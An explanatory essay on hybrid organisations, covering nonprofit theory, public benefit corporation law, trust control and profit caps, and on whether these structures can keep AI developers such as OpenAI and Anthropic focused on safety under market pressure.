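# Hybrid organisations: pursuing a mission such as safe AI under market pressure

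## What is a hybrid organisation, and why would a safety mission want one?

A hybrid organisation's stated aim is a mission rather than profit, but it depends on markets for its revenue, capital or staff. A nonprofit hospital that depends on payments from patients is one example. Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, is another, because a foundation that funds scholarly research holds the controlling stake in it. Most hybrids attract little attention, but the form became news in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week.

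OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both chose unusual legal structures out of concern for safety. The reasoning, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, is that a developer that looks only to profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money.

### The ordinary company and the nonprofit

In an ordinary for-profit company, shareholders put in money and get votes to elect the directors (control rights) and a claim on the profit left after the company has paid everyone else (a cash right). Usually the same people hold both. The directors hire and supervise the managers. Directors and managers owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue them for a breach.

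Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires directors to put shareholders' returns first when profit conflicts with another goal. But Weiss (2026) points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors may spend money on safety or ethics whenever they can plausibly present it as good for the company in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. A for-profit company can therefore be careful, but it lacks a steady reason to be more careful than is profitable.

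The votes and lawsuits exist because managers spend other people's money. They may overpay themselves, or buy other firms because they enjoy running a larger one. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and shareholders watch for them because the money lost is theirs.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its defining rule is the non-distribution constraint: the organisation may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. People often take this to mean that a nonprofit cannot make a profit, which is wrong. Many make one every year, but they have to keep the money or spend it on the stated purpose. Nor does the rule forbid salaries, and some nonprofit executives earn more than a million dollars. (Exemption from tax is a separate status, for which a nonprofit has to qualify.)

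The board of a typical nonprofit chooses its own successors because nobody outside can vote. In the United States, the state's attorney general oversees the board, but this oversight is limited. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025), a study of American hospitals, cites a 2004 count in which more than half of the attorneys general had fewer than four staff to oversee every nonprofit in the state.

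Nonprofits also differ in where their money comes from. In a 1980 article that still frames the field, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann separated donative nonprofits, which rely on donations, from commercial ones, which rely on fees. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* treats the difference as one of degree: the Salvation Army relies mostly on donations but also runs thrift shops, and hospitals rely mostly on fees but also accept donations. A commercial nonprofit is a hybrid, and in some industries it is the normal form. Only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are for-profit.

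### What each form does badly

Customers pay a company for what they get from it, but nobody pays it for sparing outsiders harm, which economists call a negative externality. *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay from Manifund, a platform that channels donations to AI safety projects, argues that companies earn money only from goods they can withhold from people who don't pay (excludable goods), and only from users who can afford them.

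Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI developer could spend $50 million on extra testing before a release, and that the testing would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs the public $20 billion. The expected harm avoided is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the cost of the testing. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $20 million, and a board that looks only at returns will skip the tests.

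The public gains from the testing whenever *pH* > *c*, where *p* is the fall in the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *c* the cost. The company gains only when *spH* > *c*, where *s* is the share of the harm that lands on the company. For very large harms *s* shrinks, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Companies do have a commercial reason to provide some safety, since users abandon a chatbot that keeps misleading them. They have less commercial reason to prevent harms that users do not notice or do not bear. McDonnell and Rozenshtein treat AI as an extreme case of this problem, calling its safety "one giant negative externality".

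A different problem with donor-funded nonprofits is that the people who pay for their work are not the people who use it. Donors have to judge from reports whether strangers are better off, whereas a diner knows at once whether a meal was good. Manifund estimates that nonprofits get feedback from donors every 3 to 12 months, when they raise funds, while companies can get it from sales in days or seconds. Donor-funded nonprofits also depend on the opinions of very few people. AI safety work has historically relied on a small set of trusted grantmakers, and Manifund doubts that their number can grow a hundredfold if the money does.

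A nonprofit can outlive its usefulness, because no owner stands to gain by closing it and moving the money elsewhere. American hospitals are the best place to look for this, since nonprofits and for-profits work there side by side. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003) found that over some twenty years the demand for acute care fell faster than hospitals' capacity, leaving "trapped capital", or money and buildings stuck where people no longer need them. About 0.9 per cent of for-profit hospitals close in a given year, and Lewellen and colleagues put the rate for nonprofits 0.7 percentage points lower. Hwang and Lund cite this as a sign that nonprofits succeed, because they last, but some of the survivors may be hospitals that ought to have closed, and we cannot tell from the closure rate alone.

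### Four kinds of market pressure

Market pressure means the penalties that customers, investors, employees and possible buyers of a company can impose for poor performance. A nonprofit that charges for its services faces pressure from customers and competing employers much as a business does. It faces less pressure from investors, because its only investors are lenders, and even less from possible buyers.

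Customer pressure is what a café faces when it serves bad coffee and loses its regulars to the one next door. Hospitals and schools that charge fees also face it, but a charity that lives on grants does not. Manifund, a nonprofit, takes a 5 per cent fee on the donations that pass through its site, partly to put itself under this pressure, since its income stops if donors and grantees no longer find the platform useful.

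A café's owner meets capital pressure when she wants to open a second shop and the bank asks to see the books of the first. Nonprofits can borrow too, and their lenders also check the books. But nonprofits cannot sell shares, so they have no investors who expect growth and complain when it fails to come. Brookings' *The governance costs of hospitals without owners*, published in 2026, describes the remaining discipline as partial, because creditors care mainly about getting their money back and trustees have no financial stake in how the hospital spends its surplus. The surplus then tends to pile up as cash or go into buildings.

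Skilled staff can always leave for a competitor. Nonprofits face this risk as much as other employers and can't offer shares to keep people, but people often accept lower pay to work for a purpose they believe in. Staff pressure can also overwhelm a board. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, 730 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Hwang and Lund interpret the letter as employees defending the mission, but the employees also stood to profit from the company's growth, so they may have been protecting their own financial interests.

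When a company is run badly, its price falls, a rival can buy it, and its managers may lose their jobs. Nonprofits have no shares to buy, but they still face some takeover pressure because one nonprofit board can hand control to another. Hospital systems buy 4.8 per cent of the for-profit hospitals in Lewellen and colleagues' sample each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits is about 2 percentage points lower. Chief executives and directors tend to leave afterwards in both cases. A nonprofit in poor financial shape is half as likely as a comparable for-profit to change hands. The quality of a nonprofit hospital's service and the amount of charity care it gave had no bearing on whether another system took it over, so takeover pressure punishes poor finances but not neglect of the mission.

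Paying customers can quickly show an organisation whether its work is any good, and investors can fund its growth, but either group can also push it towards whatever is most profitable. Giving a nonprofit control is one way for a hybrid's designer to accept the money and resist that pressure. Economists would call this a commitment device. *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, includes AI safety among the goals that a company under conventional owners would probably abandon.

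### Why AI makes the choice harder

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, but it raised too little, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. Training a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of computing, and by October 2024 the bills were more than charity could cover. OpenAI was then seeking $6.5 billion in a single round, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubted that even this would cover its future costs. That round alone was equal to more than 1 per cent of the estimated $557 billion that all charities in the United States received in 2024.

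Few people can do advanced AI work, and the largest technology firms compete to hire them. Startups normally attract them by offering shares that might be worth a fortune. Weiss regards that chance of very high gains as vital to hiring, which suggests that limiting it would make hiring harder. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect that even engineers who worry about AI's risks and do not care much about money will go where the most advanced work is being done. A nonprofit with little computing power could therefore lose the people its mission ought to attract.

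The success of a safety mission also depends on its rivals. A charity hospital that stays small still heals its own patients, but a careful AI laboratory that falls behind achieves much less, because a reckless competitor's system endangers everybody, including the careful laboratory's supporters. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if Microsoft or Google race ahead. This can be taken as an argument for a mission-led developer with enough money and products to stay at the front. It is also a reason to doubt that such a developer can remain different for long, since the surest way to keep up with competitors is to copy them. This danger is usually called mission drift, the gradual replacement of an organisation's stated aim by whatever keeps it funded.

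McDonnell and Rozenshtein see several obstacles to relying on the law alone for safety. Regulators know less than the firms they regulate and may end up serving them, research can move abroad, and governments in an arms race may be the most dangerous actors. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, argue instead for outside oversight. In a passage quoted by TIME, they say self-regulation will prove unenforceable without it, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". The two positions overlap, because McDonnell and Rozenshtein want corporate structure to supplement regulation and fear that an impressive-looking structure could lull regulators into doing less.

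All of this applies most strongly to organisations that train large models. A group that tests other companies' models, or sells tools for monitoring them, needs far less capital, so a nonprofit that charges fees may be enough.

### One label, several designs

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay, who have studied hybrids for twenty years, define them as organisations that pursue social and commercial goals at the same time. This definition is broad. A hybrid is a "third kind of organisation" only in the sense that it is neither an ordinary company nor a nonprofit funded by donations. Hybrids have no single legal form, and their designs differ mainly in who holds the control rights and who holds the cash rights.

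| Form | Who controls it | Who may take the profit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit selling services | A board that picks its own successors | Nobody; the surplus stays inside | Most US hospitals |
| Foundation-owned company | A nonprofit foundation, sometimes with few shares but most of the votes | The foundation and any other shareholders | Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Directors elected by shareholders, with a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public benefit | Shareholders | Warby Parker |
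| Trust-controlled company | Trustees who hold votes, or choose directors, to serve a stated purpose | Shareholders, or a nonprofit that holds the shares | Patagonia, Anthropic |
| Capped profit | Whoever the founders choose; at OpenAI, a nonprofit board | Investors up to a limit, the mission above it | OpenAI from 2019 until its restructuring |

An organisation can combine the structures in the table. Anthropic is a PBC, and a trust has the power to appoint some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Patagonia, the clothing company, was already a benefit corporation in 2022, when its owners gave all the voting stock to a trust and all the non-voting stock to a nonprofit. A profit cap is a limit on what investors may earn, not a legal form, and founders can attach it to more than one kind of company.

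The structures in the table also differ in strength. PBC status specifies what directors should weigh but lets shareholders choose the directors, which is why McDonnell and Rozenshtein called it a "fig leaf" when OpenAI was reportedly planning to give up nonprofit control for it. Foundations and trusts change who chooses the directors. Weiss doubts that even this is enough, because whoever supplies the money, computing power or expertise has a hold over the board regardless of the governing documents. Weiss argues that such structures must change what the company decides without driving away so much capital and talent that society ends up worse off. According to Weiss, OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions struggle to meet either condition.

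## Can an organisation stay efficient without owners who want profit?

A founder may hand control to a foundation or trust to protect the mission. Economists commonly worry that an organisation will waste money if nobody in charge gains from saving it. Yet nonprofits have long survived in competition with ordinary firms. There are several theories about why, but only some of them apply to a mission like AI safety.

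### Why economists expect waste

In 1983 the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen set out the usual argument for worrying that an organisation without profit-seeking owners will be inefficient. Residual claimants, who are entitled to the money left over after a firm pays its bills, lose a dollar whenever the firm wastes one. Shareholders in a large company are too scattered to run it, so managers propose and carry out decisions, while a board that answers to the shareholders approves the decisions and checks the results. A nonprofit also has managers and a board, but its board doesn't answer to anyone who loses money when it checks poorly.

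Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made a related point in 1972, which Hwang and Lund cite. An investor can buy shares in a poorly managed listed company, press for better managers and sell at a profit, because the share price rises as soon as the market expects an improvement. A university has no shares that an investor could buy and sell in this way.

By this reasoning, nonprofits would overpay their managers, respond slowly to demand and eventually lose to for-profit competitors. American higher education does not fit this prediction, since only about 700 of its nearly 4,000 institutions are for-profit and the rest are nonprofit or government-run.

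Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, doubt that tax breaks explain this. They point out that John Muir founded the Sierra Club in 1892, about twenty years before the modern American income tax, and that volunteers, who get no deduction for their time, supply nearly 40 per cent of nonprofits' labour. Glaeser, writing alone later, gave tax more weight and treated it as central to many nonprofits. Comparing industries can't settle the matter, because the American exemption covers schools and hospitals but not car makers.

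Fama and Jensen saw an exception to their argument. An organisation that lives on donations does better without owners, because donors would fear that owners would take their money as profit. Its largest donors often sit on the board unpaid and monitor its managers.

### Buyers who cannot check what they bought

Hansmann had already offered a more general explanation in 1980, which he called contract failure. Markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree clearly on what they will get, and find out afterwards whether they got it. When buyers can't do these things, the seller can take their money and skimp on the product. The owners of a for-profit firm keep the savings, but a nonprofit's managers can't, so buyers have some reason to trust a nonprofit more.

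Nursing homes were one of his main examples. Patients may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a 1988 finding by the economist Burton Weisbrod that for-profit homes used more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep patients quiet, than nonprofit homes did.

*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) also included, among the cases where payers can't easily check what their money bought, payments on behalf of third parties and payments for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief abroad, where the donor never sees whether the food arrived. Someone who gives an AI laboratory money for extra safety testing has a similar problem, because she can't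 easily tell whether the testers were thorough or whether the laboratory would have run the same tests without her money.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, published by the legal scholar Ira Ellman in 1982, argued that donors and customers are too different for one theory to cover both. Ellman kept contract failure as the explanation for nonprofits that rely on donors, but argued that nonprofits serving their own customers solve a different problem. The distinction matters for a hybrid because it may have both donors and customers.

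### A founder's choice, worked through

Glaeser and Shleifer modelled contract failure with a self-interested founder who chooses the organisation's legal form. She sells one unit of a product and collects the price before deciding how good to make it. Their buyer may know that the product is shoddy but can't prove it in court, whereas Hansmann's buyer can't judge its quality.

A for-profit founder keeps whatever money remains. A nonprofit founder must spend it on perquisites such as better offices or shorter hours, and she values each dollar of these at *d*, which is less than a dollar. Either kind of founder also loses *b*, through guilt or a damaged reputation, for each unit by which quality *q* falls short of a standard *Q*. Buyers correctly predict the quality each kind of founder will deliver. They pay *z* for a product that meets the standard, less *m* for each unit of shortfall they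 expect.

For illustration, suppose that quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to produce, and set *Q* = 5, *b* = 2, *d* = ½ and *z* = 20. Raising quality a little costs about *q* per unit, the slope of *q*²/2. The for-profit founder raises quality until this cost equals the 2 units of guilt she avoids with each extra unit of quality, which happens at a quality of 2. The nonprofit founder gives up only perquisites, which she values at half their price, so she raises quality until *q*/2 = 2, which gives a quality of 4.

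Whether she would choose to be a nonprofit founder in the first place depends on *m*.

| | For-profit, *m* = 1 | Nonprofit, *m* = 1 | For-profit, *m* = 4 | Nonprofit, *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 17 | 19 | 8 | 16 |
| Cost | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Money left over | 15 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Its value to the founder | 15 | 5.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Guilt | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's total | 9 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |

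When buyers care little about hidden quality, the founder does much better as an ordinary owner. When they care a lot, they mark down the for-profit's price so heavily that she gains by tying her own hands. In general, with *q*ₙ and *q*ₚ for the nonprofit and for-profit qualities and *c* for cost, she chooses the nonprofit form if

(b + m)(qₙ − qₚ) − (c(qₙ) − c(qₚ)) > (1 − d)(z − m(Q − qₙ) − c(qₙ))

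The left side is her gain from making higher quality believable, and the right side is her loss from taking the surplus as perquisites. With the figures above this becomes 2*m* − 2 > 6 − *m*/2, so the nonprofit wins when *m* is above 3.2. (Glaeser and Shleifer's printed proposition has the direction backwards, with nonprofits below the threshold, but their proof and their discussion both put nonprofits above it.)

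The threshold is higher in a richer market. If *z* is 30 rather than 20, *m* has to exceed 5.2, because the founder has more money to lose. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits. They also point out that the commitment is worthless if the founder can collect the revenue, convert the nonprofit into a company and keep the profits.

Reputation and competition can also give customers a reason to trust a seller, which may be why many hospitals are nonprofits while individual doctors, whom patients can more easily leave, are not. Diamond sellers don't need to be nonprofits either, because their customers can rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America. The institute is itself a nonprofit, presumably so that buyers will trust it not to sell favourable grades.

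Much of this depends on the founder's conscience. Quality is *b* in the for-profit and *b*/*d* in the nonprofit, so in this example the nonprofit form doubles the effect of her scruples. A founder with no guilt and no reputation to lose delivers no quality under either form.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects the idea that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. Managers want leisure as well as income, and bad work takes less effort than good work, so a nonprofit manager also gains from cheating. The nonprofit form doesn't help buyers identify honest sellers either, because adopting it costs dishonest and inefficient sellers even less. This objection is strong when managers cheat by being lazy, which the ban on paying out profits does not prevent. It is weaker when managers would cut costs for money, because the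 ban reduces the reward for doing so.

### Safety that customers do not pay for

Glaeser and Shleifer's result depends on customers being willing to pay more for quality they can't enforce. Some AI safety is quality of this kind. A bank that buys an AI system wants it not to leak clients' data, and may prefer a supplier with less reason to cut corners. But most of the people a serious accident would hurt are not customers of the company that causes it, and *m* is close to zero for harm to them.

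With *m* = 0, both kinds of firm sell at 20. The founder's total is 12 as an ordinary owner and 4 as head of a nonprofit, so a self-interested founder would never choose the nonprofit. Someone might found one anyway, and its product would be safer, with a quality of 4 rather than 2. But it would have 12 left after costs, compared with 18 for its rival. If both spent that money on growth, the nonprofit would fall further behind with every sale.

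Someone other than the customers therefore has to pay for safety. Donors are the obvious candidates, and Glaeser and Shleifer extend the model to them by assuming that the founder values each extra dollar of perquisites less as she gets more of them. A general donation to a for-profit firm makes its owner richer without changing quality. In a nonprofit, the donation makes further perquisites less attractive, so the founder spends more on quality. If a gift lowers the value of her next dollar of perquisites from 50 cents to 40, quality in the example rises from 2/0.5 = 4 to 2/0.4 = 5.

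In this model, donations to an organisation fall one-for-one as it finds other income, because donors expect their money to make less difference. City Year, an American youth service charity, had great trouble finding private donors, evidently because it already had a lot of public money. A mission-led company with growing sales should expect the same, and would then lose the donors who were paying for its mission. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that some well-endowed nonprofits keep themselves short of cash for this reason, for example by spending only 5 per cent of the endowment each year.

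A founder may also want the commitment for her own sake. Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen, whom Hwang and Lund discuss, argue that founders use foundation ownership because no contract lets them control a company after their death, whereas a foundation can carry on for them. This explanation doesn't depend on customers caring about hidden quality, so it suits an AI company whose founders distrust their future investors. It explains why founders would set up such a structure, but gives no reason to think that the company will be well managed afterwards.

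### Strong pay for measurable work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why weak incentives can be best even for an employer who cares only about results. They considered workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A school can tie a teacher's pay to test scores, but it has no good measure of whether the pupils became more curious.

In the simplest version of their model, the worker divides a single supply of effort between two tasks and does not mind which one gets it. People on a flat salary still do a fair amount of work, since most would rather do something than nothing, and they divide it as the employer asks. If the employer adds a small bonus for one task, the worker moves all their effort to it, because time spent on the other task earns no bonus. When the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract may therefore contain no bonus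 at all, even if the employer could measure one of the tasks perfectly well.

An AI company can easily measure its revenue and product launches, but not the accidents it prevents. Shares and options reward the measurable results, so a nonprofit's inability to issue shares could be an advantage in safety work. This argument is about pay rather than legal form, because an ordinary company could also pay its safety staff flat salaries. Its owners would still judge its top managers by profit, however.

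Hwang and Lund rely on a different mechanism, crowding out, in which payment by results weakens the desire to do good work for its own sake. Some laboratory experiments support it. Holmström and Milgrom's argument does not require motives to change, so it would still hold if crowding out turned out not to happen.

### Workers who care about the mission

Flat pay works only if people will do the unrewarded task, and some people are much more willing than others. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak built a theory on this in 2005. Suppose a project's chance of success equals the worker's effort *e*, effort costs the worker *e*²/2, and success is worth 0.8 to the employer. The worker gets a bonus *w* for success, plus satisfaction *t* from serving the mission, and so chooses *e* = *w* + *t*. The employer sets *w* to maximise (0.8 − *w*)(*w* + *t*), which gives *w* = (0.8 − *t*)/2.

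A worker who cares nothing for the mission (*t* = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and puts in an effort of 0.4. A worker with *t* = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and puts in an effort of 0.6. When employers with different missions compete for staff, workers tend to end up with an employer whose mission they share, and everyone needs less bonus pay. Donors can also match themselves to organisations whose mission they share. Taking money from a funder who wants a different mission has a hidden drawback, because staff will work less hard for an aim they do not share.

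Besley and Ghatak also saw a drawback. People who joined an organisation for its mission will resist changes to that mission, including sensible ones. For a hybrid trying to avoid mission drift, this resistance is partly a benefit.

But a mission is easy to state, and workers have to believe it. The economist Patrick Francois argued in 2003 that nonprofits are better at getting people to work hard out of concern for those they serve. Hwang and Lund explain that employees of a for-profit firm may suspect that their extra effort will end up as profit. This is contract failure again, with the employee in the buyer's position. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, treats the conflict between some people's monetary motives and others' non-monetary ones as the common core of nonprofit theory.

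### Purpose in place of shareholders

Hwang and Lund point to cases that contract failure cannot explain. A foundation owns 99.9 per cent of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and customers can easily judge car parts. Parents can now look up college rankings, and patients mostly choose a hospital because it is nearby or their insurance covers it. Under their "purposeful enterprise" theory, a purpose that people believe in can provide much of the discipline that shareholders provide elsewhere.

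Part of the discipline comes from purpose, which gives managers a clear rule for hard choices. Patagonia expanded its repair and second-hand business although it knew this would cut into sales of new clothes. Profit would have been a less certain guide, since growth could also have damaged the brand. Purpose also motivates staff. In one field experiment, call-centre workers raised significantly more money after they were given a higher purpose for the work. Staff and donors who believe in the purpose can also object when managers abandon it. In 2021, lenders on Kiva, a nonprofit site for small loans to entrepreneurs in poor communities, went on strike over its executive pay and growing interest in returns, and Kiva changed some of its reporting.

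Hwang and Lund's largest piece of evidence is a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which linked a clear sense of purpose to better accounting results and stock market performance. Since firms with a stock price have shareholders, the study supports the view that purpose helps a company alongside shareholders, but it doesn't show whether purpose works without them.

They also count the dividends a nonprofit does not pay as a saving, because it can reinvest the money. This is true, but nonprofits do not always spend retained money well. Some hospitals, for example, let surpluses pile up.

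Hwang and Lund do not claim that nonprofits are more efficient in general. They expect a purpose not to keep an organisation efficient if the purpose is vague, has little to do with the business, or is not why employees joined. The last problem may explain why only six of seventeen savings associations that became foundation-owned banks after 1988 survived to 2009. Hwang and Lund oppose laws that would make every company declare a purpose, because a compulsory one would convince nobody. They expect purpose to work best where competition for customers and staff is already strong enough to deter waste.

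Shareholders can also undo the arrangement. Danone, the French food company, wrote social goals into its bylaws and limited the votes of any large investor, but in 2021 an activist fund with a small stake helped force out the chief executive who had championed those goals. Donors can do damage too. Jane Stanford forced an economist out of the university she had funded because she disliked his politics, and about a tenth of the faculty left.

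The best objection to the theory is that the side with more bargaining power gets to interpret the mission. Hwang and Lund's main example of enforcement by staff is the revolt at OpenAI, where both sides appealed to the mission. One director said that destroying the company could be consistent with it, while the employees' letter accused the board of undermining it. Investors who disagree about strategy can eventually look at the profits, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether AI is benefiting humanity. The employees' own money was also at stake, so staff with shares in an ordinary company might have done the same.

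A fairer test would be a case in which employees made sacrifices to defend a mission. More than 450 Amazon employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. Hwang and Lund take this as a sign that such protests work better where there are no shareholders. But a nonprofit already controlled OpenAI when a group of employees who thought the company had become too commercial failed to persuade it to change. They left in 2021 and founded Anthropic, so OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to have sided with its board two years later.

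## Which parts of an organisation can be redesigned to protect a mission?

Employees who believe in a mission may defend it, but they can leave, and their replacements may care less. Founders who want longer-lasting protection build it into the company's legal structure. They can change what duties the directors have and to whom, who chooses the directors, who receives the profit, and on what terms anyone may buy or convert the company.

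### What directors owe

Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) is the mildest of these changes. According to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a briefing by the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board that nearly always sides with profit and one that often sides with the mission could both describe their decisions as balancing.

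Judges are unlikely to choose between profit and the mission. A director has met the duty to balance them if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not normally make a director interested, so a director with a fortune in its stock may decide how much the company spends on safety.

Founders can make the duty to balance the three interests stricter. By default, directors who fail to balance them have not been disloyal in law unless they had a conflict of interest. A charter can provide that this failure counts as disloyalty even without a conflict. Directors would then face a greater risk of paying damages, because a Delaware company may excuse them from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

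Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Shareholders in a private company worth $100 billion would therefore need $2 billion of its stock to sue, but only $2 million once it listed. The people the public benefit is meant to help cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty.

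At least every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards its board chose to measure progress, facts about its progress, and an assessment of how well it did. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

Dropping public benefit corporation (PBC) status has become easier in Delaware. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that the state used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote to adopt or abandon the status and now requires only a simple majority. The same reform ended appraisal rights on conversion, which had let dissenting shareholders demand a court-determined price for their shares. PBC status therefore gives a founder little protection against future investors, who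 can remove it once they hold just over half the votes. A charter can require a larger majority, but the founder has to add that requirement before those investors gain control.

### The duty to take the best price

PBC status makes the clearest difference when somebody wants to buy the company. In 1986, after the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon had favoured one bidder over another, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who are selling control must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Under this rule, known as the Revlon duty, if one bidder offered $100 a share for an AI company and planned to close its safety team, while another offered $90 and promised to keep it, the directors of an ordinary company would have to pursue the $100 offer.

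Until 2026 no Delaware judge had ruled in writing on whether the duty also binds PBCs. The question arose over MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. Its existing loans required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and an attempt to sell new shares had failed. Two investment funds, which already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million. In return they wanted the right to convert the old debt into shares. The conversion price was eventually set at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last financing round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to about 85 per cent.

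The company's lawyer and its chief executive favoured a shareholder vote, and shareholders with more than half the stock wrote to object to the deal and ask for one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote. Some of the shareholders sued, mainly because they thought the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed the shareholders' suit, holding that the Revlon duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). A duty to consider only price conflicts with a statute that tells directors to balance price against other things. Cook left open whether judges might still examine the reasonableness of a PBC's sale more closely than an everyday decision. The case did not require an answer, because the shareholders had accepted that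 the committee was independent and challenged only its efforts to get a high price. They never alleged that it had ignored students or the public benefit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) draws the practical lesson that the directors won without having to show that they had balanced anything.

The directors of a PBC may therefore accept the $90 bid, but they do not have to. The first board to benefit from this freedom used it to hand a student lender to two investment funds on terms that most of its shareholders appear to have opposed. The deal may well have saved the lender, and with it the mission, but the ruling protects directors whether they favour the mission or investors.

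The advantage over an ordinary company may also be small. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) points out that since 2025 Delaware has shielded deals of this kind at any company if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook would "almost certainly" have dismissed the case on that ground too. An ordinary board should still seek the best price, but shareholders now have much less chance of holding it liable if it doesn't.

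Public benefit corporation (PBC) status weakens takeover pressure but not the other pressures. Customers and staff can still leave, lenders can still set conditions, and investors still elect the board.

### Who chooses the directors

Founders who want more than permission to pursue a mission can keep control of the votes. A company can issue several classes of share with different rights, and many technology companies give founders' shares ten votes each and investors' shares one. If this gives the founder a majority of the votes, investors cannot remove the founder, and nobody can buy the company against the founder's wishes. The founder still faces market pressure, because customers can leave and the founder loses a lot of money if the company does badly. The arrangement also protects the mission only while the founder keeps control and cares about the mission, and founders eventually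 sell, retire or die.

A golden share can partly protect a company's mission. It carries little or no claim on profit but lets its holder veto a short list of decisions, such as selling the company or rewriting its charter. The British government kept golden shares in several companies that it privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce, so that foreign buyers could not take them over. A veto over sales removes takeover pressure, but the holder cannot use it to make managers delay a product or hire more safety researchers.

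The golden share needs a holder that will outlast the founder and has no reason to sell, such as a purpose trust where the law allows one. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can take them to court. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so there may be no beneficiary with a reason to act if the trustees neglect their duties. Whoever writes the trust has to name somebody to enforce it and decide who will choose new trustees. The trust can also hold shares that elect directors, as Anthropic's does. This gives it far more power than a veto, because directors hire and dismiss the chief executive.

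An organisation can place a for-profit subsidiary under a nonprofit parent, as OpenAI did. The parent has a duty to a charitable purpose, and its board appoints the subsidiary's directors. Investors in the subsidiary can refuse to buy more shares but cannot vote out its directors. The state attorney general can intervene if the parent neglects its purpose, whereas no official can do this for the public benefit of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The structure does not reduce the leverage of customers, staff or lenders.

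A more radical proposal is to let the public choose the board. The legal scholar Christopher Stone suggested in the 1970s that large American corporations should have some "general public directors". In Nebraska, voters already elect the boards of the public power districts that supply much of the state's electricity. Those voters pay the bills, so they notice when the boards waste money. The right electorate for an AI company would be harder to find, because a serious accident would hurt people all over the world, few of whom could judge whether a director had done well. Even if voters replaced investors in choosing the board, the company would still depend on investors for money.

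### Who gets the profit

A profit cap funds the mission only if the company is worth more than the cap, whereas a foundation's equity stake provides some money at lower values too. Suppose investors may receive at most $100 billion from a company and a foundation receives the rest. If the company is worth $10 billion, the foundation gets nothing, and if it is worth $1 trillion, the foundation gets $900 billion. With a 25 per cent stake and no cap, the foundation would get $2.5 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second.

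The two arrangements also give the foundation different incentives to take risks. A foundation with a stake loses money whenever the company's value falls, but one that is paid only above a cap has nothing to lose while the company is worth less than the cap, and a great deal to gain from a gamble that might push its value higher than that. If the foundation also controls the company and wants the money for its good works, the cap shifts some of the investors' incentive to take risks to the foundation, which was supposed to be careful.

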